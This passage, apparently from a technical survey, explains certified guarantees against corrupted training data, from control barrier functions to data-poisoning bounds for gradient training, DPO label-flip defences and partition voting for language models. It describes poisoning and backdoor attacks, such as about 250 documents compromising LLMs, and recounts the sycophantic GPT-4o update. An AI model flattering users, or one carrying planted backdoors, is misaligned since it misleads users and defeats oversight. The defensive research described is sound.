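When the equation is known, demonstrations can also be used to learn the barrier function. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) fits a function h that is positive on the states an expert visited safely, and proves under smoothness conditions that h is a valid barrier. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) allows for bounded errors in the equation and the sensors, and tests the method on a simulated car that steers by camera.

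The proof has to get from finitely many recorded states to all the states between them. For the continuous-time pole with d = 0.7 and h = 1.5 − x, the barrier condition from the earlier example becomes

0.8 − 1.2x − u ≥ 0

If the expert applied full force at x = 1, the left side of the condition is 0.6. For the same input, it falls by 1.2 per unit of x, so this recording proves the condition for every lean from 1 to 1.5. If the expert had applied only −0.5, the left side would be 0.1 and the recording would cover leans only up to 1.08. The general conditions have the same form. The recordings must be closer together when they leave smaller margins or when the learned function and the models can change faster. A hesitant demonstrator leaves small margins, so the method needs many more recordings from her.

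Safe demonstrations contain no unsafe states, so the learner has to decide how to classify states that no demonstrator visited. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) infers the limits that the expert seems to respect, and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) continues this line of work. Wrong demonstrations cause a different problem. If a driver regularly follows the car ahead too closely but has not yet crashed, her states count as safe. A proof that the car stays inside the learned safe set may then be correct, even though that set includes states where the car is too close to the one ahead.

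### People who react

Unlike wind, which is unaffected by changes to an autopilot, people change their behaviour when a robot changes its own. This matters more for some of these methods than for others.

Worst-case proofs still hold when a person reacts to the system, as long as she stays within the assumed bound, for the same reason that they hold against an attacker who watches the state. Gain bounds also hold. For example, the bound on the gap between imitator and expert holds even though the imitation error depends on the states the imitator has reached.

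Methods based on samples are more vulnerable when people react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react, and argue that if she does, she will mostly help by keeping out of the robot's way. This is plausible for a small drone near the ceiling, but people who try to avoid each other can still get in each other's way, as when two people meet in a corridor and step to the same side. A set fitted to recordings has a similar weakness. If workers flinch when the robot arm speeds up, the interval from −3 to 4 centimetres describes their hands only near a slow arm, and an engineer cannot use it to justify a faster one, because the higher speed changes how their hands move.

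Sadigh's planner deliberately uses other drivers' reactions. Its car may edge into the next lane so that an attentive driver slows down and leaves a gap, and in her user study the planner did influence what people did. Such a plan is safe only if the driver responds roughly as predicted, which a distracted driver will not do. The planner therefore has to be accompanied by the search for bad behaviour within δ, with δ estimated for drivers who face this particular car. Earlier, 299 measurements without a large push were enough to bound the probability of one at 1 per cent. With people, that count strictly has to start again whenever the controller changes.

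## Training treated as a dynamical system under corrupted data, 2018 to 2026

A wrong demonstration or label harms a model through training. Each training step slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, so an error at one step affects where all later steps start. In the equation x⁺ = f(x, u, w), the state x is the parameters, f is the training step, and w is the difference between the data received and the correct data. The input u is the settings the engineer chooses, such as how far the parameters move at each step. If she fixes these settings in advance, bounding the trained model is a verification problem.

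*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) describes the same system from the attacker's side, with the corrupt data as the control input. Deliberate corruption does not fit the usual assumption in machine learning theory that training examples are independent draws from one distribution, so Zhu proposed optimal control as a better foundation. He suggested limiting how much control an adversary has over the learner as a general defence. He also warned that a common framework does not by itself produce efficient solutions, since training dynamics are usually highly nonlinear.

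### A learner whose errors fade

Most models learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and its gradient shows how the loss changes as each parameter increases. The computer averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

θ⁺ = θ − α × (average gradient)

Here θ stands for the parameters and α is the step size.

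The simplest case has one parameter and predicts the same number every time, for example the score that visitors give a restaurant. For a label y and the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient is θ − y. If the correct labels in every batch average ȳ and wrong labels shift that average by w, the training step becomes

θ⁺ = (1 − α)θ + α(ȳ + w)

With α between 0 and 1, each step keeps a share 1 − α of the old error and adds α times the new one. If |w| never exceeds d, the error after k steps is at most

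(1 − α)ᵏ × (initial error) + (1 − (1 − α)ᵏ) × d

This is input-to-state stability with a gain of 1. If a learner starts with no error, its error never exceeds the largest |w|, no matter how long training lasts or who chooses the wrong labels. If scores run from 0 to 10 and at most one in 100 per batch is wrong, d is 0.1. The step size α affects only how fast the error changes. With α = 0.1, a single bad batch with w = 0.1 moves θ by 0.01, and half of that shift is gone after seven clean steps.

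### An interval that contains every possible model

For a neural network there is no such formula, so a computer has to bound the parameters numerically. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this by set propagation and call their method Abstract Gradient Training. They consider two threat models:

- A bounded adversary may alter up to n training examples, changing each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. For labels that name a class, the change can be a switch to any other class.
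- An unbounded adversary may replace up to n examples with anything at all.

In both cases the adversary knows everything about the training run, including the initial parameters and the order of the data.

The method runs alongside ordinary training and keeps an interval from θ_L to θ_U for each parameter. At the start, both ends equal the initial value. For a bounded adversary, each batch of b examples then requires three calculations:

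1. For every example, bound the gradient over all parameter values in the current intervals, once with the example as it is and once with the worst allowed change to it.
2. Add up the upper bounds for the unchanged examples, add the n largest increases that a change could cause, and divide by b. This gives an upper bound G_U on the average gradient. The lower bound G_L follows in the same way.
3. Set θ_L⁺ = θ_L − αG_U and θ_U⁺ = θ_U − αG_L.

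The first calculation accounts for corruption in earlier batches, because the intervals contain every parameter value that corruption could have produced. The second adds the corruption in the current batch.

In one example, the one-parameter learner starts at θ = 0 with α = 0.5 and trains on the same batch at every step, with labels 1, 2, 2 and 3. One label may be off by up to 1. The average gradient at the start is −2, and a wrong label can shift it by up to 0.25 in either direction, so θ is between 0.875 and 1.125 after one step.

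| Step | Clean training | Computed interval | Values that corruption can really produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 to 1.125 | 0.875 to 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.19 to 1.81 | 1.31 to 1.69 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −12.2 to 16.2 | 1.75 to 2.25 |

The computed interval is sound but soon becomes too wide to be useful, even though actual training shrinks this learner's errors. A parameter that is too high has a larger gradient, which pulls it back down. The third calculation pairs the top of the interval with the gradient from the bottom, so the bound omits this correction. The existing width then grows by a factor of 1 + α per step instead of shrinking by a factor of 1 − α. The verifier for the pole's neural controller lost precision in the same way when it ignored that two neurons depended on the same x. With a step size of 0.01, the effect is small over ten steps, which multiply the existing width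 by only 1.1.

Having many parameters adds further slack, because the method picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real adversary has to corrupt the same n examples for all of them.

In a neural network, the first calculation passes intervals forward through the layers to bound the outputs, then backward to bound the gradients. With plain interval arithmetic, this takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, which bounds a network's output with linear functions, to networks whose weights are only known to lie in intervals. CROWN tends to give tighter bounds than plain intervals for deep networks but looser ones for shallow networks, so they compute both and keep the tighter result.

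### From parameters to predictions

Suppose the one-parameter model recommends a restaurant if θ is above 1. After two steps the computed interval starts at 1.19, so no corruption within the threat model can change the recommendation. If the threshold were 1.25, the certificate would fail, but this would be a false alarm because corruption can't actually push θ below 1.31.

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The method bounds every score over all parameters in the final intervals. A prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The certified accuracy is the share of test images whose predictions are both correct and certified. It is a lower bound on the accuracy of any model that the adversary could have caused training to produce.

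### Clipping limits each push but not their sum

An unbounded adversary could put a label of 1,000,000 into the batch of four, which would move θ by about 125,000 in one step. No finite interval covers every such label. Sosnin and colleagues therefore change the training procedure for this threat model and clip every gradient, so that any component above κ becomes κ and any component below −κ becomes −κ. The upper bound on the average gradient is then

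(sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ) / b

and the lower bound uses the b − n smallest lower bounds and −nκ. In the example, the first gradients are −1, −2, −2 and −3. With κ = 3 and one arbitrary replacement, their average lies between −2.5 and −0.5, so θ after one step is between 0.25 and 1.25 whatever the false label is.

Clipping limits how far one training example can move a model's parameters. In control terms, it turns an unbounded disturbance into a bounded one, which an engineer cannot do with a physical disturbance such as wind. The guarantee applies only to models trained with clipping.

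Clipping caps the effect of each corrupted gradient, but many small effects can still add up. With a step size of 0.1, clipping at 1 and 1 per cent corrupt data, an adversary can turn one gradient in 100 from +1 into −1. This changes the average gradient by 0.02 and θ by 0.002 in each step. If the clean step brings neighbouring parameter values closer together, the total effect stays small, as it did for the first learner. But if the clean step is only non-expansive, meaning that it never moves two values further apart but may not bring them closer, the changes can accumulate, and θ may drift by 20 after 10,000 steps.

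Such a drift occurs if half the labels are −100, half are +100, and θ starts at 0. Every gradient is far above 1 in size, so clipping reduces each to +1 or −1. In a clean batch these cancel, so nothing pulls θ towards the average label of 0. If the adversary changes one label per batch of 100 from −100 to +100, the batch has 49 labels of −100 and 51 of +100, and θ moves up by 0.002 at each step until it is close to 100.

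Without clipping, the same corruption would shift the batch average by 2, and the error would never exceed 2. Clipping protects the learner from absurd labels, but here it also removes the pull that made the learner robust to plausible ones. The pull remains if the labels are close enough together that clipping does not change the clean gradients.

Regularisation, a standard technique, can restore the pull towards zero by adding a small term, σθ, to the gradient after clipping. The drift then stops where σθ balances the 0.02 from the corrupt data, at θ = 0.02/σ. For σ = 0.01, this is θ = 2.

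### Power meters, digits, retinas and steering

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The table lists how they trained and how long a training step took on their server.

| Task | Examples | Batch size | Passes through the data | Ordinary step | Step with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power consumption | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.12 s | 0.25 s |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
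| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 | 0.10 s | 0.96 s |
| Steering angles | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 | 42 s | 53 s |

They describe the extra time as typically less than a factor of two, but for the retinal scans it is nearly ten.

For household power, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicts a number, and the certificate bounds its mean squared error. The bound remained informative even when the adversary could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in every batch. It was looser for wider or deeper networks and tighter for larger batches, because a fixed number of corrupt examples makes up a smaller share of a larger batch. With a larger step size, the network learned faster, but the bound also loosened faster.

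For the digits, the adversary could change only labels. Because the images were clean, Sosnin and colleagues could safely reduce each one to 32 numbers first. Each batch contained the whole data set, so three passes meant three training steps. The certified accuracy exceeded that of randomized smoothing, an earlier method for linear models, only when few labels were wrong. It never exceeded that of data partitioning, in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer.

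The experiment on retinal scans is the closest to the example of the tired radiologist. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest disease class, Drusen. They then trained its last layers further on batches in which 3,000 of the 6,000 scans showed Drusen. If the adversary could change only labels, the extra training provably improved accuracy until about 600 of those 3,000 scans were mislabelled. At that point the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network, so the benefit was no longer certain, though 600 wrong labels would not necessarily undo it. In a simulation with random mislabelling, accuracy fell noticeably but stayed within the certified bounds.

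When the adversary could alter each pixel of the Drusen images by up to 0.02, instead of changing the labels, the guarantee reached the same point at roughly 500 scans. Even with clean training data, certified accuracy was below 50 per cent if the adversary could change the test images by 0.009 per pixel.

In the last test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network on five videos to estimate a car's steering angle from a camera image. They then adapted its final layers to a sixth video with difficult lighting, where the recorded steering angles might be wrong. The adaptation improved the network's accuracy on the new video. The error bound grew with the number of wrong angles, at a rate that depended strongly on how wrong each angle could be.

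### What a certificate for a training run covers

The limit n applies to corrupt examples per batch, not per data set. If a run has 100 batches and n = 10, the certificate covers 1,000 corrupt examples spread evenly, but not 11 in one batch. Someone who knows only that the data set contains at most ten wrong labels can still use the certificate, because no batch can then contain more than ten.

When more examples are wrong, the order of the data matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of a large data set is wrong and the engineer draws batches of 10,000 at random. A batch then contains about 100 wrong examples, give or take 10, so a bound of n = 150 wrong examples per batch would cover nearly every batch. An adversary who can influence the order could put far more into one batch, and the guarantee would fail. Random order therefore allows a smaller n, but the guarantee is then only probabilistic.

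Useful bounds usually require larger batches and shorter training than normal. As the one-parameter example shows, each further step widens the interval even if real errors would fade. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers, and they are looser for classification among many classes than for yes-or-no decisions or numerical predictions. In the retinal and steering tests, Sosnin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training only the last layers on data that could be corrupted. The certificate is conditional on the earlier layers, so it does not cover corruption in the data used to train them.

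### Exact bounds for very small runs

In November 2025, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues) replaced the step-by-step intervals with one large optimisation problem covering the entire training run. For each example i, a variable sᵢ is 1 if the adversary corrupts it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of all sᵢ is at most n. Other yes-or-no variables record which neurons are active. The equations of every training step become constraints, and a solver looks for the smallest and largest final value of each parameter.

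This removes several sources of slack. The same sᵢ applies to all parameters and all steps, so n now counts corrupt examples in the whole data set. The top of an interval also keeps its own gradient, and two steps of the one-parameter learner give the correct range, 1.31 to 1.69. The constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown activations, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. Such programs can take exponential time to solve.

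The test used 128 points in a plane, 14 batches and a classifier with ten parameters. The adversary could flip one label. The widths in the table are sums over all ten parameters.

| Method | Total width of the intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, step by step | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear approximation, whole run | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Exact constraints, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Exact constraints, five batches at a time | 52.2 | 54,634 s |
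| Exact constraints, whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The exact constraints help little if the solver handles one batch at a time, because between batches it keeps only the intervals and loses information about which parameter values occur together. Handling five batches at a time gave a wider result than handling the whole run at once, and took 17 times as long.

A single flip allows only 128 corrupted data sets, so Sosnin and colleagues could train a model on each and compare its parameters with the intervals. For every parameter, some flip reached each end of the exact interval. Retraining 128 times would have been an easier way to prove the result for this task, but ten flips give about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Even the exact version is slightly loose when it certifies predictions, because it combines extreme values from the final intervals that no single flip produces together.

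The exact problem needs a copy of all parameters for every training step, and it cannot represent cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Sosnin and colleagues still relied on intervals for the four larger tasks. In their new comparison on the digits, data partitioning took about 20 hours of computing for 3,000 models and the interval method took a few seconds, but data partitioning gave the stronger guarantee in every case.

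All these certificates assume that the order of the data, the initial parameters and the settings stay the same when the data change. In practice, engineers often adjust the step size after seeing the result and train again. Corrupt data could then influence the settings too, which the certificates would not cover.

### An adversary who watches the learner

Some models never stop learning, such as a chatbot that a company keeps updating from users' feedback. A user can then see how the model has changed before giving more feedback. The intervals of Abstract Gradient Training cover this case, since they hold for every sequence of corruptions within the per-batch limit, but they may widen without end. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the learner's average loss over an unlimited time.

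In one model, each new training example is corrupt with a fixed probability ε, as if a small share of a large population of users were hostile. The adversary sees all the parameters and chooses each corrupt example from an allowed set, but cannot choose when corrupt examples occur. The parameters are then the state of a Markov decision process in which the adversary picks the actions.

The certificate uses a function λ of the parameters that plays a similar role to a Lyapunov function. For any choice of λ, the long-run average loss is at most the largest value, over all parameters θ and all allowed corrupt examples, of

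(expected value of λ after the next step) − λ(θ) + loss(θ)

If c is that largest value, the loss at each step is at most c plus the expected decrease in λ. Summing these decreases over many steps leaves only the first and last values of λ, whose effect on the average becomes negligible in a long run.

Take the one-parameter learner again, with α = 0.1 and one example at a time. Clean labels have mean 0 and variance 1, 1 per cent of the labels are corrupt, a corrupt label z can be anything from −10 to 10, and the loss is θ². The expected value of θ² after a step is at most

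0.81θ² + 0.018|θ| + 0.0199

With λ = 6θ², the quantity to maximise becomes −0.14θ² + 0.108|θ| + 0.1194, which has a maximum of 0.140 at |θ| = 0.39. No adversary of this kind can cause a higher average loss, however he reacts to θ. The loss would be 0.053 with clean data and 0.114 with an adversary who always answers 10. A bound on |w| alone would be far weaker, because it would have to allow an error of 10 as if every label could be corrupt.

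Bose and colleagues also compute such certificates for linear classifiers with regularisation. The force towards zero keeps the parameters within a distance of 1/σ from the origin, so they cannot drift away. The engineer can then choose the step size and σ to minimise

(loss on clean data) + (weight) × (certified loss under attack)

This is a modest form of synthesis that produces a few settings instead of a controller. The person training the model does not know the clean distribution in advance, so Bose and colleagues chose the settings on similar tasks. For telling the digit 1 from 7, they used pairs such as 4 and 9. They tested corruption rates from 1 to 5 per cent on three image collections, and the loss under simulated attacks always stayed below the certificate.

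For mean estimation, they report that adding random noise to the training steps reduces the damage. This is puzzling, because in their formula more noise can only raise the certified loss.

Bose and colleagues' last experiment uses HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people scored for helpfulness and correctness. An existing language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model learns to predict the score from them. With badly chosen settings, the predictor was vulnerable both according to the certificate and in simulated attacks. Only the linear model was trained, and they leave deep learning to future work.

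The average rate of corruption over time can be low even when much of the data from one day is corrupt. If several hostile users coordinate to give feedback in the same hour, they also violate the assumption that corrupt examples arrive independently.

### Recovery or divergence

No method in this section comes near the scale of a large language model, which has billions of parameters and trains for millions of steps. In *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether a theory with only a few variables could predict if a training run will "recover or diverge" after corrupt data, hostile gradients or a change of settings. AISI says it knows of no prior work on this question.

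The one-parameter model that learns an average recovers from any single bad batch if the step size α is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the previous error, so training diverges even on clean data. If corruption moves θ onto the flat part of the loss created by clipping, θ stays there.

When a loss has two minima, training can also return to zero loss after corruption but end with a different model. For example, the loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has gradient θ³ − θ, and training with small steps settles at either −1 or 1. If corrupt data push θ from 1 to 0.1, it returns to 1 once the data are clean, but if they push it to −0.1, it continues to −1. The loss falls to zero again in both cases, so an engineer who watched only the loss would not notice that the model had changed.

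A neural network's loss landscape has too many valleys to map parameter by parameter. AISI therefore looks for summary quantities, such as how well the gradients align with the data, and for equations that describe how these quantities change during training. It also asks whether a few interventions at critical moments could keep a run on course, or whether training needs continuous feedback control. With feedback, the training settings would respond to the state of the run, and the engineer would need to synthesise a controller.

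## Human preference judgements and their errors, 2023 to 2026

When someone compares two chatbot answers, it can be unclear what counts as an error because there is often no known correct answer, unlike the correct average that the learner predicting restaurant scores can return to. Even so, one simple model of preference training fits the control equation exactly.

### How comparisons train a language model

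The usual assumption about how a rater chooses between two answers to a prompt is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a hidden quality score r, and a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first fits a reward model, a network that estimates r from many comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high estimated scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as, the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. If the rater preferred A to B, DPO computes

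z = β × [log(p(A)/p_ref(A)) − log(p(B)/p_ref(B))]

and adjusts the language model to reduce −log σ(z). Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, and p_ref is the same for the reference model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The bracket is then log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, z is 0.139, which corresponds to a prediction that raters prefer A 53 per cent of the time. If somebody records the choice the wrong way round, training lowers the probability of the better answer and raises that of the worse one.

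### What goes wrong in the judgements

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in several public data sets. The estimates are 1.4 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 per cent for HelpSteer, 39 per cent for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48 per cent for SHP, which comes from Reddit. Random labels would be wrong half the time, so on this estimate the SHP labels carry almost no information. However, a label that the method flags need not be a mistake, because raters also disagree when a question is ambiguous or when they hold different values, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out.

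Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers. They agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56 per cent of the time, while the data set's own researchers and annotators had agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time. Wu also tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. In four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some wrote a justification for the answer they had rejected. A written justification is therefore a poor check on whether the recorded label is the one the rater intended. The missed swaps do not show that the original choices were bad, because participants no longer had both answers in front of them.

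Raters also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who scored the same content more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another data set, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, including three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 17 per cent of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs is a small sample, and scoring content differs from choosing between two answers, but in larger preference data sets the same person is rarely asked the same question twice.

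Independent errors average out as more raters are added. If each of 11 raters is wrong with probability 0.3, the majority is wrong in about 8 per cent of cases; with 101 raters, it is wrong in fewer than one case in 50,000. Adding raters does not remove a bias that most of them share. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a pattern in the harm ratings, where the less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Whether the remaining ratings would train a better model is an open question.

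The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other common biases. Raters tend to favour long answers and fluent answers, even when the fluent ones are wrong, and raters' standards drift over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change a rater's state during a session and so distort many labels in the same direction.

OpenAI encountered a shared bias in April 2025. Within days of releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it withdrew the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that its changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its tests before the release had mostly looked good.

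An experiment by Wu shows that standard tests can miss damaged preference labels. He trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels swapped at random. Swapping 10 per cent lowered the models' accuracy in predicting human choices by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at a swap rate of 16 per cent for a model with 86 million parameters and 33 per cent for one with 2 billion. Swapping half the labels leaves no information about quality in the data, and choosing the top-scoring answer out of 64 was then no better than choosing at random. The top score still rose with the number of candidates, and it partly tracked the length of the answer.

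Language models also have weaknesses as judges. When Wu explicitly pressured thirteen of them, the median model gave up its stated preference in 91 per cent of trials.

### A flipped label is a push of fixed size

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels. Its theory covers log-linear policies, in which each answer has a fixed list of numbers ψ, called features, and a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ). Training changes only the parameters θ.

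For a pair in which the rater preferred A to B, let v = ψ(A) − ψ(B). The DPO formula then becomes z = β(θ·v − b), where b depends only on the reference model. Reversing the label changes the signs of v and b, and therefore of z. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the gradients are

with the correct label: −β(1 − σ(z))v

with the reversed label: βσ(z)v

difference: βσ(z)v + β(1 − σ(z))v = βv

The parameters have dropped out of the last line. A flip of this pair adds the same vector to its gradient at the first training step as at the last. Yang and colleagues had used this fact in an earlier paper to design attacks. For N pairs and a step size α, training follows

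θ⁺ = θ − α × (clean gradient + w), where w = (β/N) × (sum of v over the flipped pairs)

Here w is an additive disturbance, like the push on the pole. If the largest feature difference has length Ψ, then k flips produce a w of length at most kβΨ/N.

How far can such a w move the trained model? Yang and colleagues do not state the following bound, but it takes only a few steps. Add the penalty (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|² to the loss, where θ_ref are the parameters of the reference model. At the optimum for clean data, the clean gradient is zero. At the optimum for corrupted data, it has to equal −w, so that the two cancel. The penalty makes the gradients at any two points differ by at least λ times the distance between them. The two optima are therefore at most |w|/λ apart, and

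shift of the optimum ≤ kβΨ/(Nλ)

If 100 of 10,000 pairs are flipped, with β = 0.1, Ψ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the shift is at most 0.1. If the clean model is equally likely to give either of two answers whose features differ by 1, the corrupted model's split between them is at most 52.5 to 47.5. With 3,000 flips, the shift can reach 3 and the split 95 to 5.

Increasing λ tightens the bound but also reduces how much the model learns from the preferences. By the same argument, all 10,000 preferences together can move the optimum at most βΨ/(2λ), or 5, from the reference model, and doubling λ halves both this limit and the bound.

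For large neural networks, a fixed number of corrupted examples can do as much damage in a large data set as in a small one, although the bound suggests that a fixed number of flips matters less as the data set grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to compromise models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A possible reason is that a backdoor concerns only prompts with a rare trigger, so extra clean data on other subjects does little to counteract it. These experiments used documents rather than preference pairs, but the researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning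 data. For attacks of this kind, the number of corrupted examples is more informative than their percentage.

### Leaving out the pairs with the largest pushes

The length of βv does not depend on which answer is labelled "preferred", so a defender can compute it for every pair even if the data are already corrupt. Yang and colleagues' method Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest values before training, without trying to identify false labels. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

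Suppose there are ten pairs, two with a β|v| of 1 and eight with 0.2, and an attacker can flip two labels. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. If the defender removes the two large pairs, the attacker can shift it by up to (0.2 + 0.2)/8 = 0.05. But removing those pairs can also move the average away from the clean average over all ten, by up to (2 × 0.2 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.24.

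The distance between the trained parameters and those of clean DPO is at most the sum of these two errors divided by μ, the smallest curvature of the loss in the region where training takes place. This guarantee holds for any set of at most K flips and any number of training steps. Training has to stay within a region of radius R because the curvature can approach zero far from the reference model. The penalty increases the denominator to μ + λ, but it also adds λR to the numerator because Yang and colleagues still compare with clean DPO without a penalty.

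As stated, the guarantee does not justify trimming. The two worst-case errors in the example add up to 0.29, more than the 0.2 that an attacker can cause when there is no defence. The sum also exceeds the undefended error for any data set in which the remaining pairs still have some influence. Trimming helps if the discarded pairs contain much the same information as the others, so that losing them causes far less error than the worst case. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds do not rank the methods.

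In their main experiment, they flipped 48,000 of 160,000 SHP labels and trained a log-linear policy with 384 parameters. The table shows how far each resulting policy was from the clean DPO policy, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means the two policies are identical.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips of the pairs with the largest pushes | Flips chosen to steer the model |
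|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for changes in the data distribution | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trimming works very well if the attacker flips exactly the pairs that trimming removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding data, since trimming 30 per cent of a clean data set gives the same figure. Against the attack that steers the model towards a chosen policy, trimming removes only 42 per cent of the false labels and does worse than plain DPO. The correction for random noise, which subtracts the expected effect of independent flips, is the best method when flips are independent and the worst when an attacker chooses them. The attacks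 barely change WDPO's results, but they are far from clean DPO's even without an attack.

Yang and colleagues call a rate of 30 per cent a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. In smaller tests on three data sets with 5 per cent of the labels flipped, every method with the penalty ended up further from clean DPO than plain DPO did. The limit K is also hard to choose. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the model closest to clean DPO on held-out data. In 21 of 36 runs this K was smaller than the number of flips, so the guarantee did not apply. A real defender would not have the clean policy to compare with.

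The comparison also treats the original SHP labels as correct, although *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* classifies nearly half of them as noise. A policy close to clean DPO is therefore not necessarily good.

For a full language model, the effect of a flip depends on θ, so the ranking of the pairs can change during training. Wu's experiments are another reason for caution. When he swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the reward model learned almost nothing, but swapping the 30 per cent with the largest difference did little harm. One would expect the reverse in a log-linear model, where pairs with a large difference in reward tend to have large feature differences.

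### Voting among separately trained models

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a data partitioning method called Deep Partition Aggregation in 2020. Models trained on disjoint parts of the data, called shards, vote on every prediction. It gave stronger guarantees than parameter intervals for handwritten digits, and it doesn't need a log-linear policy or any knowledge of the training method.

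A corrupted example can affect only the model trained on its own shard. In the worst case that model moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. No k corrupted examples can change the result if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

If 20 models vote 14 to 6, the lead is 8, so the result withstands three corrupted examples, but four could produce a tie. A unanimous vote of 20 models withstands nine corrupted examples, and a unanimous vote of 500 withstands 249. Adding clean data raises these limits only if the developer also trains more models, which gives each model a smaller share of the data and usually makes it perform worse.

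### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token therefore does not hold if the attacker can change the third. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) solve this by having all models vote on the first token, adding the winning token to the text, and repeating this for each later token. If the attacker has too few corrupted examples to change the outcome of any vote, the first token stays the same, so the second vote starts from the same text, and likewise for every later token. The certificate for the whole passage is the weakest of its tokens' certificates.

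Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability. It is stricter than necessary, since changing an answer's opening from "You should clean the counter" to "To clean the counter" does no harm. They therefore also define validity, which means that the attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful text.

Forcing a model to output a particular harmful token can take many more corrupted examples than changing its output at all. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with nine votes for A, seven for B, four for C and none for a harmful token D. One corrupted example can produce a tie between A and B, so stability can't be certified. To make D win, the attacker has to take votes from whichever token is currently ahead. After five changes D has five votes, but another token still has at least six, so the attacker needs a sixth change. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition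 Aggregation, computes this minimum number of changes for any vote.

They first applied it to tool calls, in which a language model operates other software, for example to make a payment. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with a billion parameters. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, about 0.5 per cent of the data, to change the tool chosen by the models' vote. A certified call can still be wrong, however. The vote picked the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before this training.

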